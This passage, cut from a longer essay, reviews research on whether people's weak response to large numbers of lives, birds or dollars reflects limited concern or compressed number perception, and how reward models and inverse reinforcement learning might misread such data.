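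The psychologists Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed in 2009 that the flattening comes from the death tolls people usually hear about. As Olivola explains for the British Academy, people judge a death toll by comparing it with others, and most fatal events kill very few people. Suppose someone remembers ten events that killed 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 100 and 5,000 people. A new event with 4 deaths is worse than five of them, one with 50 is worse than eight, and one with 1,000 is worse than nine. Events with 10,000 and 10 million deaths are both worse than all ten, so if judgement depended only on this ranking, they would seem equally bad.

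This version of the model has a ceiling, but the ceiling would move whenever the person heard about a larger disaster, so it is hard to regard it as a fact about what lives are worth to them. The model also predicts that people in countries used to mass deaths will respond differently from people in countries like Britain, where a medium-sized disaster is shocking.

### Gambling with lives

Gambles can reveal a utility curve for lives, as they can for money. In one laboratory experiment, participants chose between a safe option and a gamble, in matching choices about human lives and public money. One gamble offered an even chance of saving 50 people or nobody. The researchers varied the number of people the safe option would save until each participant was roughly indifferent between the two options. Choices about lives differed from choices about money mainly when losses were possible. Participants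 were more averse to losing lives than to losing money, and they gave less weight to the chances of loss when lives were at stake.

The experiment used an exponential utility function,

u(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α,

where x is the number of lives saved and α measures the curvature. If α is positive, utility has a ceiling of 1/α. If it is zero or negative, there is no ceiling. Choosing this formula therefore has large consequences. Suppose someone is indifferent between saving 20 people for certain and an even chance of saving 50, and takes the odds at face value. The exponential function then has an α of about 0.016, and saving 42 people is already half as good as saving everyone on Earth. A power function fits the same choice with an exponent of 0.76. It has no ceiling, and saving ten times as many people is always 5.7 times as good.

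No one could distinguish these functions using a choice about 50 people. Hypothetical gambles over millions of lives would distinguish them, but people's answers would depend on whether they could picture such large numbers.

*Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* asked people about hypothetical fires, air crashes and accidents at sea. Participants tended to choose risky rescues over safe ones. Under expected utility, this would mean that each additional death matters less than the one before, as numbing predicts. Yet participants were no less willing to save one more life when more people were in danger. When the researchers separated attitudes to probability from attitudes to deaths, they found that most participants gave the bad outcome less weight than its probability warranted, and that each further death mattered more to them than the last. Participants probably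 chose risky rescues because they were optimistic that the rescues would succeed.

### Disasters and extinction

Some safety regulators also treat additional deaths as increasingly bad. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants allow a yearly probability of up to one in 100,000 for accidents that kill at least 10 people, but only one in 10 million for accidents that kill at least 100. The limit for the larger accidents is therefore a hundred times lower, when counting every death equally would make it only ten times lower.

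Under such a rule, the badness of an accident rises roughly with the square of the number of deaths, with no sign of a limit. However, each additional life saved adds less value than the last. If 100 people are in danger, saving the first 50 provides 75 per cent of the value of saving them all, because each further death would have added more harm than the one before. Data on disasters can therefore show both diminishing value for each life saved and increasing harm from each life lost.

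Regulators may also be counting other harms, such as the destruction of a community or the loss of public trust. Christoph Rheinberger's experiments, published in 2010, found no such aversion to large accidents among laypeople or hazard experts, so the rule may not reflect what the public wants.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued, using similar outcomes, that the step from near-extinction to extinction is much worse than the first step because it prevents all future generations from existing. Fewer than a quarter of the Americans in the study agreed that the step to extinction was worse.

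Someone who counted every present life equally would also call the first step worse, because it kills four times as many people as the second. The answer therefore shows only that most people did not give the lives of future generations enough weight to reverse the comparison, not that they were numb to large numbers of deaths. About half found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters did when survival would lead to a utopia. If people's concern for future lives had a low ceiling, these prompts should have made little difference.

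Caviola and other colleagues later asked more directly about adding people to the world, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People thought it good to create new happy people. They also cared about average happiness, and even preferred adding suffering people to a more miserable world because this raised the average. Participants also valued total happiness, which, unlike the average, increases when a population grows and everyone is equally happy. They valued the total more strongly after the researchers encouraged them to reflect.

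### "No amount of cash"

People sometimes refuse to compare lives with money. The charity evaluator GiveWell commissioned IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* in 2025 to help it weigh the two. Interviewers in Kenya asked people to choose between a programme that saved one more child's life and one that gave cash to poor families. Roughly a quarter of respondents said no number of additional cash recipients would persuade them to choose the cash. A 2019 study found much the same.

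If these answers are sincere, they imply that the total value of cash transfers never reaches the value of one life. Either the value of helping more and more families has a ceiling below the value of one life, or a life is infinitely more valuable than any amount of cash. Neither case implies a ceiling on the value of lives, because saving two children could still be twice as good as saving one.

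Many respondents were probably rejecting the question, so the answers probably don't mean either of these things. Nearly all respondents also said that no amount of cash could outweigh access to family planning for one young woman who was not yet pregnant, and it is hard to believe that they valued this infinitely.

People in similar circumstances put finite values on their own safety. In *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,820 poor people in Ghana and Kenya about small reductions in the risk of death for themselves and their children. Their answers implied a value of a statistical life between about $67,000 and $90,000, after adjusting for local prices. The implied values were similar when the same people chose between saving lives and giving cash, but the answers of those who always chose to save lives set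 no upper limit on how much they valued a life. Estimating their values requires a statistical model, and the estimates become less reliable as more people always choose to save lives.

Refusals are less of a problem when the question doesn't involve money. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) asked 20,000 people in seven countries whether they would take a drug that lengthened their life but left their household in poverty. The average and median answers both implied that people would accept at most about two years of poverty for one more year of life. The question was about people's own lives, not strangers', but the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that life can't be traded off against anything.

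### What changes the answers

As with the birds, flat answers may not reflect a limit on people's concern. Several simple changes in how researchers present the facts greatly change people's answers.

The best-studied way to make people more sensitive to the number of lives saved is to show them the options side by side. In a study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, students first set their grant thresholds, then ranked three treatments that would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 people from diseases affecting different numbers of people. Most now favoured saving the largest number, and only about 16 per cent ranked the treatments by the proportion saved.

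*Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) reviews similar reversals in donations. In one experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues, people who saw both numbers were willing to give twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100, but people who saw only one number were willing to give no more for 200 than for 100. In recent experiments, people who saw several appeals gave more to larger groups of victims. Butts and colleagues excluded studies of this kind from their meta-analysis, so its finding applies only to appeals that people see in isolation.

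Meier looked for the same effect among more than 60,000 campaigns on the fundraising website GoFundMe, where visitors see many appeals at once. Among campaigns in the same category and with similar descriptions, those showing more people in their main picture raised at least as much money as those showing fewer. But the picture often doesn't show how many people the money will help, so this is stronger evidence against compassion fade than it is evidence that donors consider how many lives are at stake.

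Another technique, unit asking, is to ask people how much they would do for one person before asking how much they would do for the whole group. Hsee and colleagues found in 2013 that it increased donations to the group. In *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023) tested it in three studies with 3,442 people. The participants played officials at an aid organisation, rated projects to treat an infectious disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and named the highest acceptable cost.

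Unit asking backfired in the first two studies, where people who had already rated a project for fewer patients were less motivated to support the project for the group. It worked in the third study, but only when the single patient belonged to the group people were about to help. Moche and colleagues also told participants in the first study that a normal project cost $600 to $1,000, which probably discouraged them from scaling their bids to the number of patients.

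Expertise seems to make people more sensitive to a programme's impact, but their valuations still rise less than proportionally. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024), Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked senior US government officials to value public programmes that differed in their impact. A one per cent larger impact raised the officials' valuations by 0.33 per cent, compared with 0.21 per cent among the general public. At those rates, a programme with ten times the impact is worth about 2.1 times as much to an official and 1.6 times as much to a member of the public.

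Toma and Bell then tried showing two programmes side by side and converting the total cost into an annual cost per person affected. These aids raised the officials' figure to about 0.53 and the public's to about 0.42, so officials valued ten times the impact 3.4 times as much, and the public 2.6 times as much. Even at the lowest of these rates, value would grow without limit if the rate stayed constant.

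Context can also change the overall value people place on a life. In *Information effects on lay tradeoffs between national regulatory costs and benefits*, Johnson and Finkel asked Americans what national cost would be justified to prolong a given number of lives, or how many prolonged lives would justify a given cost. Comparing the figures with familiar amounts and breaking large numbers into smaller ones raised the average value of prolonging one life from $4.5 million to $13.8 million. Some people's answers implied values below $10,000 or above $1 billion per life. The most common reasons were inattention, strong opinions about regulation, and difficulty turning their views into numbers.

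In a later experiment, 600 Americans considered regulations of different sizes. Some saw regulations that would save 10, 100 and 1,000 lives and named an acceptable cost for each. Others saw regulations costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion and said how many lives each would have to save to justify its cost. In both groups, a tenfold increase in the number shown generally changed the answer by less than tenfold.

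Suppose people multiply their answer by five when the number they are given is multiplied by ten, starting from 10 lives for $100 million. People who see the lives first will pay $500 million for 100 lives, so the value of each life falls from $10 million to $5 million. People who see the costs first will ask for 50 lives in return for $1 billion, so the value of each life rises to $20 million. The experiment likewise found that the value per life fell in the first group, which by itself would suggest that additional lives lose value, but rose in the second, which would suggest that they gain it. The simplest explanation is that people adjust their answers too little when the number they are given changes.

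## Does the mind compress large numbers?

People who give similar answers for 10 lives and for 100 may value every life equally but fail to grasp how much larger the second number is. Under number compression, pairs of numbers with the same ratio feel about equally far apart, so the step from 10 to 100 feels about as big as the step from 100 to 1,000. If the mind represents quantities this way, people's answers about money and lives could level off at large numbers even if they value each additional dollar or life as much as the last.

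### Placing numbers on a line

The best-known evidence comes from the Mundurucú, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon whose language has few number words. In *Log or Linear?* (2008), Dehaene, Izard and colleagues showed 33 Mundurucú adults and children a line on a screen, with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. They presented other numbers as sets of dots, series of tones or spoken words, and asked participants to point to where each belonged on the line. The only two practice trials used the end points, so participants had to decide on the spacing themselves.

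On an evenly spaced line from 1 to 10, the middle is 5.5. The Mundurucú put 3 or 4 there, close to the logarithmic midpoint of 3.2 (the square root of 10). American adults evenly spaced both number words and sets of up to ten dots, which they could easily count. But they too compressed the scale when they had to estimate, as with tones or sets of 10 to 100 dots.

Mundurucú participants with the most schooling spaced numbers evenly when they heard them in Portuguese, but still compressed the larger ones when they saw dots or heard the numbers in their own language. The same person can therefore use either scale, depending on how the number is presented. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that everyone starts with the compressed scale and learns the even one through education.

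However, where people point on a line may not reveal how their minds represent numbers. *Money counts* describes the objection that people use strategies such as judging proportions, which can produce curved or straight answers without a mental scale of that shape. Chesney and Matthews (2013) point out that many kindergartners cannot name written numbers above 10. A child who spaces the familiar numbers evenly and crowds the rest together at the "big" end will produce answers that look logarithmic. This explanation fits the Mundurucú results poorly, because people can see a set of dots without knowing any symbols, and because Dehaene and colleagues tested for a pattern of two straight lines and ruled it out. In *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* (2009), they acknowledged that the task may draw on a general competence.

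The amount of compression also depends on which numbers people are asked to place on a number line, which would not happen if the mind used a fixed logarithmic scale. On a line from 1 to 1,000, adults compressed the scale when most of the 14 numbers they were given were small, but came close to even spacing when the numbers were evenly spread.

Even an exactly logarithmic mental scale would be unbounded, although a billion would feel only three times as far from 1 as a thousand does.

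### A million, a billion and "really big"

Fortunes and death tolls can be far larger than the numbers in these experiments. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to place much larger numbers on a line from a thousand to a billion. About half placed them accurately. Nearly all the others put a million about halfway along the line, although it belongs only a thousandth of the way along.

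A logarithmic scale would also put a million at the midpoint. But these participants spaced numbers evenly within each half of the line, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were equally spaced items on a list. The table shows where three rules would put numbers on a line from a thousand to a billion.

| Number | Even spacing | Logarithm | Equally spaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 45% | 25% |
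| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 67% | 50.5% |
| 500 million | 50% | 95% | 75% |

According to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, about 35 per cent of participants followed the third rule. They could compare 2 million with 800 million, but many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. Under a logarithm, the steps from 490 million to 980 million and from 980 million to 2 billion should feel about equally large, because both are roughly doublings. Under the third rule, the second step is less than a twentieth the size of the first. A follow-up, *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, found that the estimates of most or all participants jumped near the boundaries between number words. Inaccurate participants pulled numbers towards the middle of each category, while accurate ones exaggerated the differences within categories.

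If people think in categories, their sense of number could have a ceiling. Each new word from "thousand" to "trillion" multiplies the quantity by 1,000 but would add only one equal step to how large it feels, so perceived size would grow roughly like a logarithm until the person ran out of familiar words. Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016), in *Dealing with Big Numbers*, suggest that a few categories such as "big" and "really big" may cover a vast range of unfamiliar numbers. All sums in a person's last category might then feel much the same, even if the person would value the extra money.

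Such a ceiling would be easy to raise. In one of the exercises that Resnick and colleagues tested on 80 undergraduates, students drew ten metre-long timelines, the first covering 20 years and the last 4.6 billion. On each new line, they marked where all the earlier ones would fit. The exercise took about 45 minutes and made their estimates of long times and distances more accurate. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students' average error was 23 mm on a line at the scale of billions and 12 mm on one at the scale of millions. After an exercise with feedback, the error for billions was about as small as for millions.

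Larger numbers are not always harder to place on a number line. *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* found that people were as accurate with millions as with thousands, on lines that went up to 100 million. They may have ignored the zeros.

Changing the units can also help people tell large amounts apart. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which 392 people read about possible US relief packages for COVID-19. The costs were shown either as totals ($100 billion and $2 trillion) or per person ($1,200 and $24,000). People were more sensitive to the difference when they saw the cost per person. The larger amount is 20 times the smaller in both pairs, so a purely logarithmic sense of number would separate them equally well. At the scale of billions and trillions, people seem to be less sensitive to differences than a logarithm would predict.

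### A noisy logarithm

When people estimate how many dots are on a screen without counting, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number. They also tend to overestimate small sets and underestimate large ones. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, set out a model in which both patterns come from making the best use of an imprecise signal.

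Suppose the mind registers a quantity X as

r = ln X + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has variance ν². The person also has a prior, meaning an expectation of which quantities are likely in this situation. Let the prior for ln X be a normal distribution centred on ln M, with variance σ². The best estimate weighs the signal against the expectation according to how reliable each is:

estimate of ln X = β·r + (1 − β)·ln M, where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

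Since the noise averages zero, the typical estimate of X is

M·(X/M)^β.

With no noise, β is 1 and the estimates are accurate. As the signal gets noisier, β falls toward zero and the person relies more on what they expected.

For example, suppose someone expects sums of around $100, with σ = 1 and ν = 0.5. Then β is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

| True sum | Typical estimate |
|---|---|
| $10 | $16 |
| $100 | $100 |
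| $1,000 | $631 |
| $1 million | about $158,000 |
| $1 billion | about $40 million |

The estimate for a billion dollars is far too low. But the estimates have no upper bound, because every tenfold increase in the true sum multiplies the estimate by 6.3.

A different prior could cap the person's estimates. If the person were certain that no sum could exceed $1 million, no signal, however strong, would produce an estimate above that. Participants in an experiment might reasonably believe something like this, because researchers do not give participants such large sums.

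Expectations may also affect the noise itself. The theory of efficient coding holds that the mind has limited precision and devotes most of it to the quantities it expects to meet. Khaw and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin, in which people were better at judging which of two written numbers was larger when the experiment used a narrower range of numbers. They also cite experiments in which people estimated the number of dots they saw. The curve of those estimates changed with the range and bent more when people had to do a second task at the same time, so it depends on the situation as well as the person.

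The same noise can make people look averse to risk. Suppose someone wants only to maximise their average winnings, and must choose between a certain sum C and a chance p of a prize X. If they perceive both sums through the same noise and prior, they accept the gamble half the time when p·X^β = C^β, or

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

With an even chance of winning and a β of 0.8, the prize must be 2.4 times the certain sum, although 2 times would be fair. A researcher who assumed that people perceive the sums exactly would infer isoelastic utility of the winnings, with η = 1 − β = 0.2.

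Because β is above zero, this spurious η is always below 1, so noise alone cannot make it look as if utility has a ceiling. Nor can it hide one. If a person really has isoelastic utility of wealth and perceives each possible level of wealth through this noise, their choices will suggest an η of roughly

1 + β(η − 1).

At a β of 0.8, a true η of 0.5 is estimated as 0.6 and a true η of 2 as 1.8. The noise moves the estimate towards 1, the threshold above which utility has a ceiling, but never past it. This result depends on a prior that allows for sums of any size.

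### Are noisier people more cautious?

Number compression could explain why people are cautious about trivial bets. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, one participant could pay 5 cents for an even chance of a prize. The participant was equally likely to accept or refuse when the prize was about 10.7 cents, 7 per cent more than the 10 cents that would make the bet fair. Rabin's theorem implies that if diminishing marginal utility of wealth caused this caution, the participant would also be absurdly cautious about large bets. In the noisy-coding model, a β of about 0.91 would produce the same caution, and the participant would require the same extra 7 per cent at any stakes.

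To test this, Khaw and colleagues gave each of 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices between a guaranteed sum and a 58 per cent chance of a prize. The guaranteed sum ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was between one and four times as large. The numbers were not round, which discouraged exact arithmetic. They repeated each choice several times in random order to see how consistently the students answered.

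As the model predicts, how often students gambled depended mainly on the ratio of the two sums. Students whose choices were more erratic also tended to be more cautious. In the model, noise causes both. In standard models with curved utility and random errors, caution and inconsistency are unrelated, and these models fitted the data less well.

The model's predictions were less accurate for prizes above about $50. Students gambled on these less often than predicted, perhaps because they thought such large prizes were unlikely in an experiment. Higher stakes also made Holt and Laury's participants more cautious. Khaw and colleagues accept that diminishing marginal utility may add to people's caution when the sums are large.

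*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), a second study by the same economists, found that the logarithm of people's bids for lotteries rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the prize. In their model, all the caution again came from noise. But the model assumes that people want only to maximise their average winnings, so fitting it cannot show that they do. A power utility function would also produce the same straight line. To separate how people perceive amounts of money from how they value them, researchers need to measure perception independently or change it while keeping the amounts the same.

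In 2014, Dan Schley and Ellen Peters used separate tasks to measure how accurately people represent numbers. People who were less accurate showed more apparent diminishing marginal utility and more risk aversion. Schley and Peters proposed that people always perceive a sum X as a fixed power of X. Khaw and colleagues object that someone whose perception was distorted in exactly the same way each time could learn to correct for it, whereas no one can recover information lost to random noise.

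In 2018, Garcia and colleagues repeated the Columbia experiment and added a separate task in which people judged which of two sets of dots was larger. (Barretto-García and colleagues published an expanded version in 2023.) People who were less precise about dots made more erratic and more cautious choices between gambles. Some gambles showed written sums and others showed pictures of euro coins, and choices were more erratic with the coins.

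These correlations are good evidence that perception matters, but they do not show how much, because people who are precise with numbers may also be better at working out the average value of a gamble. Experiments that change the conditions are more convincing. Frydman and Jin made choices between lotteries less erratic by narrowing the range of prizes, and other researchers made people more cautious by giving them something to remember while they chose. Neither change affects what a dollar is worth, so part of people's behaviour in small gambles must come from how they process the problem. No experiment here measures how large that part is or shows that it would be the same for a choice involving a million dollars.

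### Gambles without risk

The economist Benjamin Enke and others argue more broadly that people respond too weakly to a quantity, such as a price, a probability or a number of people, when they find it hard to work out how it should affect their decision. This is known as behavioural attenuation, and it can occur even when people perceive the number accurately. An analysis of a million decisions about 11,000 pairs of lotteries found that complexity made choices much noisier, and that this noise can make people appear risk-averse.

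In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) looked for the same errors where there was no risk. Participants valued lotteries that paid the contents of one box drawn at random from 100 boxes of money. They also valued "mirrors" of these lotteries, which paid the average of all 100 boxes. In an example from the research blog Data Colada, the lottery is a 10 per cent chance of $25, and its mirror is a certain $2.50.

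People valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, tending to overvalue them when few boxes contained money and undervalue them when most did. Those who made larger errors with mirrors also gave lotteries values further from their average payout. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk is a response to complexity.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions, and may have thought that mirrors paid out like lotteries. They also chose plainly worse options at 5 to 10 times the rate in previous studies. Among the remaining quarter, the median valuation of mirrors was at or close to the correct amount, while the median for lotteries was not.

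Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that people made fewer mistakes as they got feedback. Even among participants who made no mistakes on the questions, the *mean* value given to mirrors was still wrong in the predicted direction, and errors with mirrors still correlated with similar behaviour in lotteries. About three quarters of all deviations were in the predicted direction.

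Both sides can be right about the numbers. If six people out of ten value a $2.50 mirror correctly, three say $6 and one says $1, the median is correct but the mean is $3.40. The careful participants' results suggest that many people can value a complicated but certain payment correctly and still value a real gamble at more or less than its average payoff. Arithmetic errors alone do not explain that gap. But a sizeable minority make errors that look like attitudes to risk, and averages across all participants include these errors.

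One later critic accepts that people misvalue riskless payments but denies that this counts against prospect theory, since people could follow the same pattern whether or not risk is involved. In 2026, researchers compared three methods of identifying choices that people could improve on, and the methods did not all identify the same choices. Economists therefore have no agreed way to separate people's mistakes from what they really want.

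### Small sums and exact numerals

The largest prize in the Columbia experiment was about $126, and most experiments with dots use no more than a hundred. In studies of millions and billions, people mostly mark where a number belongs on a line rather than judge what the quantity is worth. The work of Landy and colleagues is a partial exception, because they also asked people to evaluate imaginary political strategies. People who spaced the number words equally on the line tended to be more optimistic about strategies that would achieve very little.

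Written numerals also allow exact comparisons. As Khaw and colleagues say, no one offered a choice between $20 and $22 would take the $20 because the two amounts feel alike. They think people fall back on an approximate sense of size when they know the numbers but can't easily turn them into a decision. For instance, when people estimated product prices from memory, their errors grew in proportion to the price, even though they had originally seen exact prices.

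Compression is therefore a more plausible explanation when people turn a single number into a payment or rating than when they compare two numbers directly. There is also a limit to how much flattening it can explain. If people paid in proportion to their typical estimate of the number of birds, β would have to be about 0.02 to produce the nearly flat bids in the bird study, which means the noise would be about seven times as wide as the range of numbers they expected.

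## Can a preference learner tell limited concern from limited perception?

A preference learner is a computer program that uses people's choices, ratings or statements to infer what they want. Its designers supply a model of how people choose, and the program searches for the values that make the observed behaviour most likely under that model. The inferred values can depend heavily on the model. In the bird study, the mean bid to save 200,000 birds was only $8 higher than the mean bid to save 2,000. Depending on its model, a program could attribute this small difference to a limit on how much people care about birds or to a limit on how well they take in large numbers.

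### From choices to values

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to collect as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward function that would make them behave well.

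Most of these programs assume one of three models of behaviour, which Skalse and Abate set out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the simplest, people always choose the best option. In the second, called Boltzmann rationality, they choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(k × value), where k measures how consistent they are, so they usually pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones. In the third, people give up some reward to keep their actions varied.

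Developers of language models usually work from comparisons. People see two answers and pick the better one, and a program called a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. If 88 per cent of people prefer A, the difference in scores is ln(88/12), or about 2. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the comparisons constrain only differences, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

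### Any values can explain any behaviour

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A program that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long work takes can infer that the student wanted to meet the deadline, but one built on the assumption that people overvalue immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

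More observation would not necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supposed that a program already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They treated this behaviour as the output of a "planner", which turns the person's reward function R into actions:

planner(R) = behaviour.

For any R, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore R and always produce the observed behaviour. Even perfect knowledge of behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

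The natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

- The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always fails.

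Each one needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that, since running any explanation reproduces the behaviour. A realistic account must also specify how strong each of the person's biases is and when it applies, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and the result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

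They conclude that a preference learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else has acted irrationally. But they may well disagree about the assumption that matters for the bird bids, that a flat response to numbers is a mistake.

### Three explanations of the bird bids

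Suppose three preference learners fit the mean bids of $80, $78 and $88. The first assumes that people perceive the number of birds, n, correctly and that its value levels off. The second assumes that every bird has equal value but that people perceive the number through compression. The third assumes that people pay a fixed amount for taking part, whatever the number. Their best fits are roughly

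saturating value: bid = 83.5 × n/(n + 100)

compressed number: bid = 66.7 × n^0.0207

fixed payment: bid = 82.

| | Saturating value | Compressed number | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 birds (actual mean $80) | $80 | $78 | $82 |
| 20,000 birds (actual mean $78) | $83 | $82 | $82 |
| 200,000 birds (actual mean $88) | $83 | $86 | $82 |
| 2 million birds | $83 | $90 | $82 |
| Extra payment for 200,000 instead of 2,000, seen side by side | $4 | $85 or more | nothing |
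| Payment for another 200,000 when 200,000 are already safe | 2 cents | $86 | $82 |

All three come within about $6 of every actual mean, and each mean has a standard error of about $11, so the bids alone give no reason to prefer one explanation to another.

Other evidence counts against compression as the whole explanation. The exponent is the β of the noisy-logarithm model, and such a low β requires the variance of the noise to be about 47 times the variance of people's prior expectations. The coin-toss choices from 1951 suggested a β of about 0.91. With that β, a bid of $80 for 2,000 birds would rise to about $5,300 for 200,000. Those choices involved a few cents, and people may perceive numbers of birds less clearly. But even if bids rose by $37, the top of the study's confidence interval, β would be only 0.08 and the noise variance would be 11 times the prior variance.

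Asking about 2 million birds would not help much. Individual bids varied so widely that a study would need around 3,500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from $78 to $90. Even if researchers found that rise, it could also be explained by people perceiving the numbers accurately and valuing n birds in proportion to n^0.0207.

A side-by-side choice is more informative. Suppose people can save either 2,000 birds or 200,000 at the same price. If their perception of the numbers were as noisy as the fitted curve requires, and their expectations had a standard deviation of one log unit, they would choose the smaller programme by mistake about 32 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone would make that mistake with both numerals in front of them. If people read the numbers accurately in this comparison, those who valued every bird equally would consider the larger programme a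 hundred times as good and would pay at least $85 more for it, while those whose concern had nearly levelled off at 2,000 birds would pay only about $4 more.

That question barely distinguishes saturating value from a fixed payment. The last row of the table does distinguish them, using the design of Diamond's wilderness experiment. If 200,000 birds are already safe at no cost to the donor, someone whose concern saturates will pay almost nothing to save more, whereas someone who pays a fixed amount for taking part will still pay it. People in the wilderness experiment kept paying.

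Researchers could also vary how hard the numbers of birds are to read. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) models giving by people who perceive sums of money imprecisely and so fall back on a default, and it presents the stakes as sums that people have to calculate. If imperfect perception causes the flat bids, harder arithmetic should flatten them further, and clearer numbers should make them steeper. If concern is limited, neither change should matter much. However, someone who ignores the number entirely has a β of zero and pays the same amount every time, so in that extreme case compression and a fixed payment predict the same separate bids.

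### Differences too large to measure

Even when people perceive everything correctly, comparison data can make their utility look bounded when it isn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 10 produces about one contrary choice in 22,000, and a difference of 20 produces about one in 485 million. A few thousand comparisons are too few to distinguish between these differences.

Suppose 1,000 people all prefer saving a thousand lives to saving one. This is good evidence that the difference in scores is at least 5.8, but it is also consistent with any larger difference. If another 1,000 people all prefer saving a million lives to saving one, the data look the same. Without a limit on the scores, the fitting procedure would keep raising both indefinitely. Designers often prevent this by penalising large scores, which then stop rising once the penalty outweighs the tiny improvement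 in fit. A thousand lives and a million lives would end up with the same score, and the apparent ceiling would come from the penalty.

Comparing a thousand lives directly with a million would reveal a further gap, but not its size if everyone again chose the larger number. A learner infers the size of a gap from how often people choose the worse option, so people who never make mistakes are the hardest to learn from. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore excludes people whose choices contain no randomness.

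Another approach is to build up a large difference from smaller ones, through intermediate options. This works best when people are fairly evenly divided at each step, because an error of about one percentage point in a strong preference can greatly change the result. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers data in which 99 per cent of people prefer A to B and 2 per cent prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that 67 per cent prefer A to C. But if the trained model estimates the first figure at 99.99 per cent, the implied share rises to 99.5 per cent, and if it estimates 98.01 per cent, the implied share falls to 50 per cent.

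A program that learns from choices between gambles doesn't need to observe rare mistakes. Suppose saving nobody has a utility of zero, and someone is indifferent between saving a thousand people for certain and a 1 in 500 chance of saving a million. If they maximise expected utility, saving the million is worth 500 times as much to them as saving the thousand. But the program then needs to know how much weight people give to small chances.

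### A ceiling chosen by the designers

Some training methods assume from the start that value levels off. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained language models on examples labelled good or bad, using a value function adapted from prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky's original function values a gain of z at z^0.88, which has no ceiling. It proved numerically unstable in training, so the researchers replaced it with a logistic curve. For a good answer,

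value = λ/(1 + e^(−b(r − z₀))).

Here r measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the trained model is to give the answer than the starting model was, and z₀ is a reference point. The value never exceeds λ, and b controls how quickly it levels off. An answer reaches 90 per cent of the maximum value when r is 22 units above z₀ at the default b of 0.1, or 4.4 units above it at a b of 0.5.

When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, one model's score on a set of difficult reasoning problems fell from 52.6 to 6.1. But this is evidence about how to train a language model, and r measures probability, not money or lives. The researchers also proved that, with a fixed reference point, two reward functions can predict the same comparisons while implying different values on this curve. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons how close people are to the ceiling.

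### When the model of human error is wrong

If designers are unsure how people make mistakes, they might let the program learn this from data too. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people who had biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence and moved around a grid of good and bad squares. The program inferred which squares they valued, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum reward it could obtain by acting on its inferences.

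| What the program assumed about people | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| They always choose optimally | 67% |
| They are Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Their biases are unknown, but their rewards are known for some tasks | 90% |
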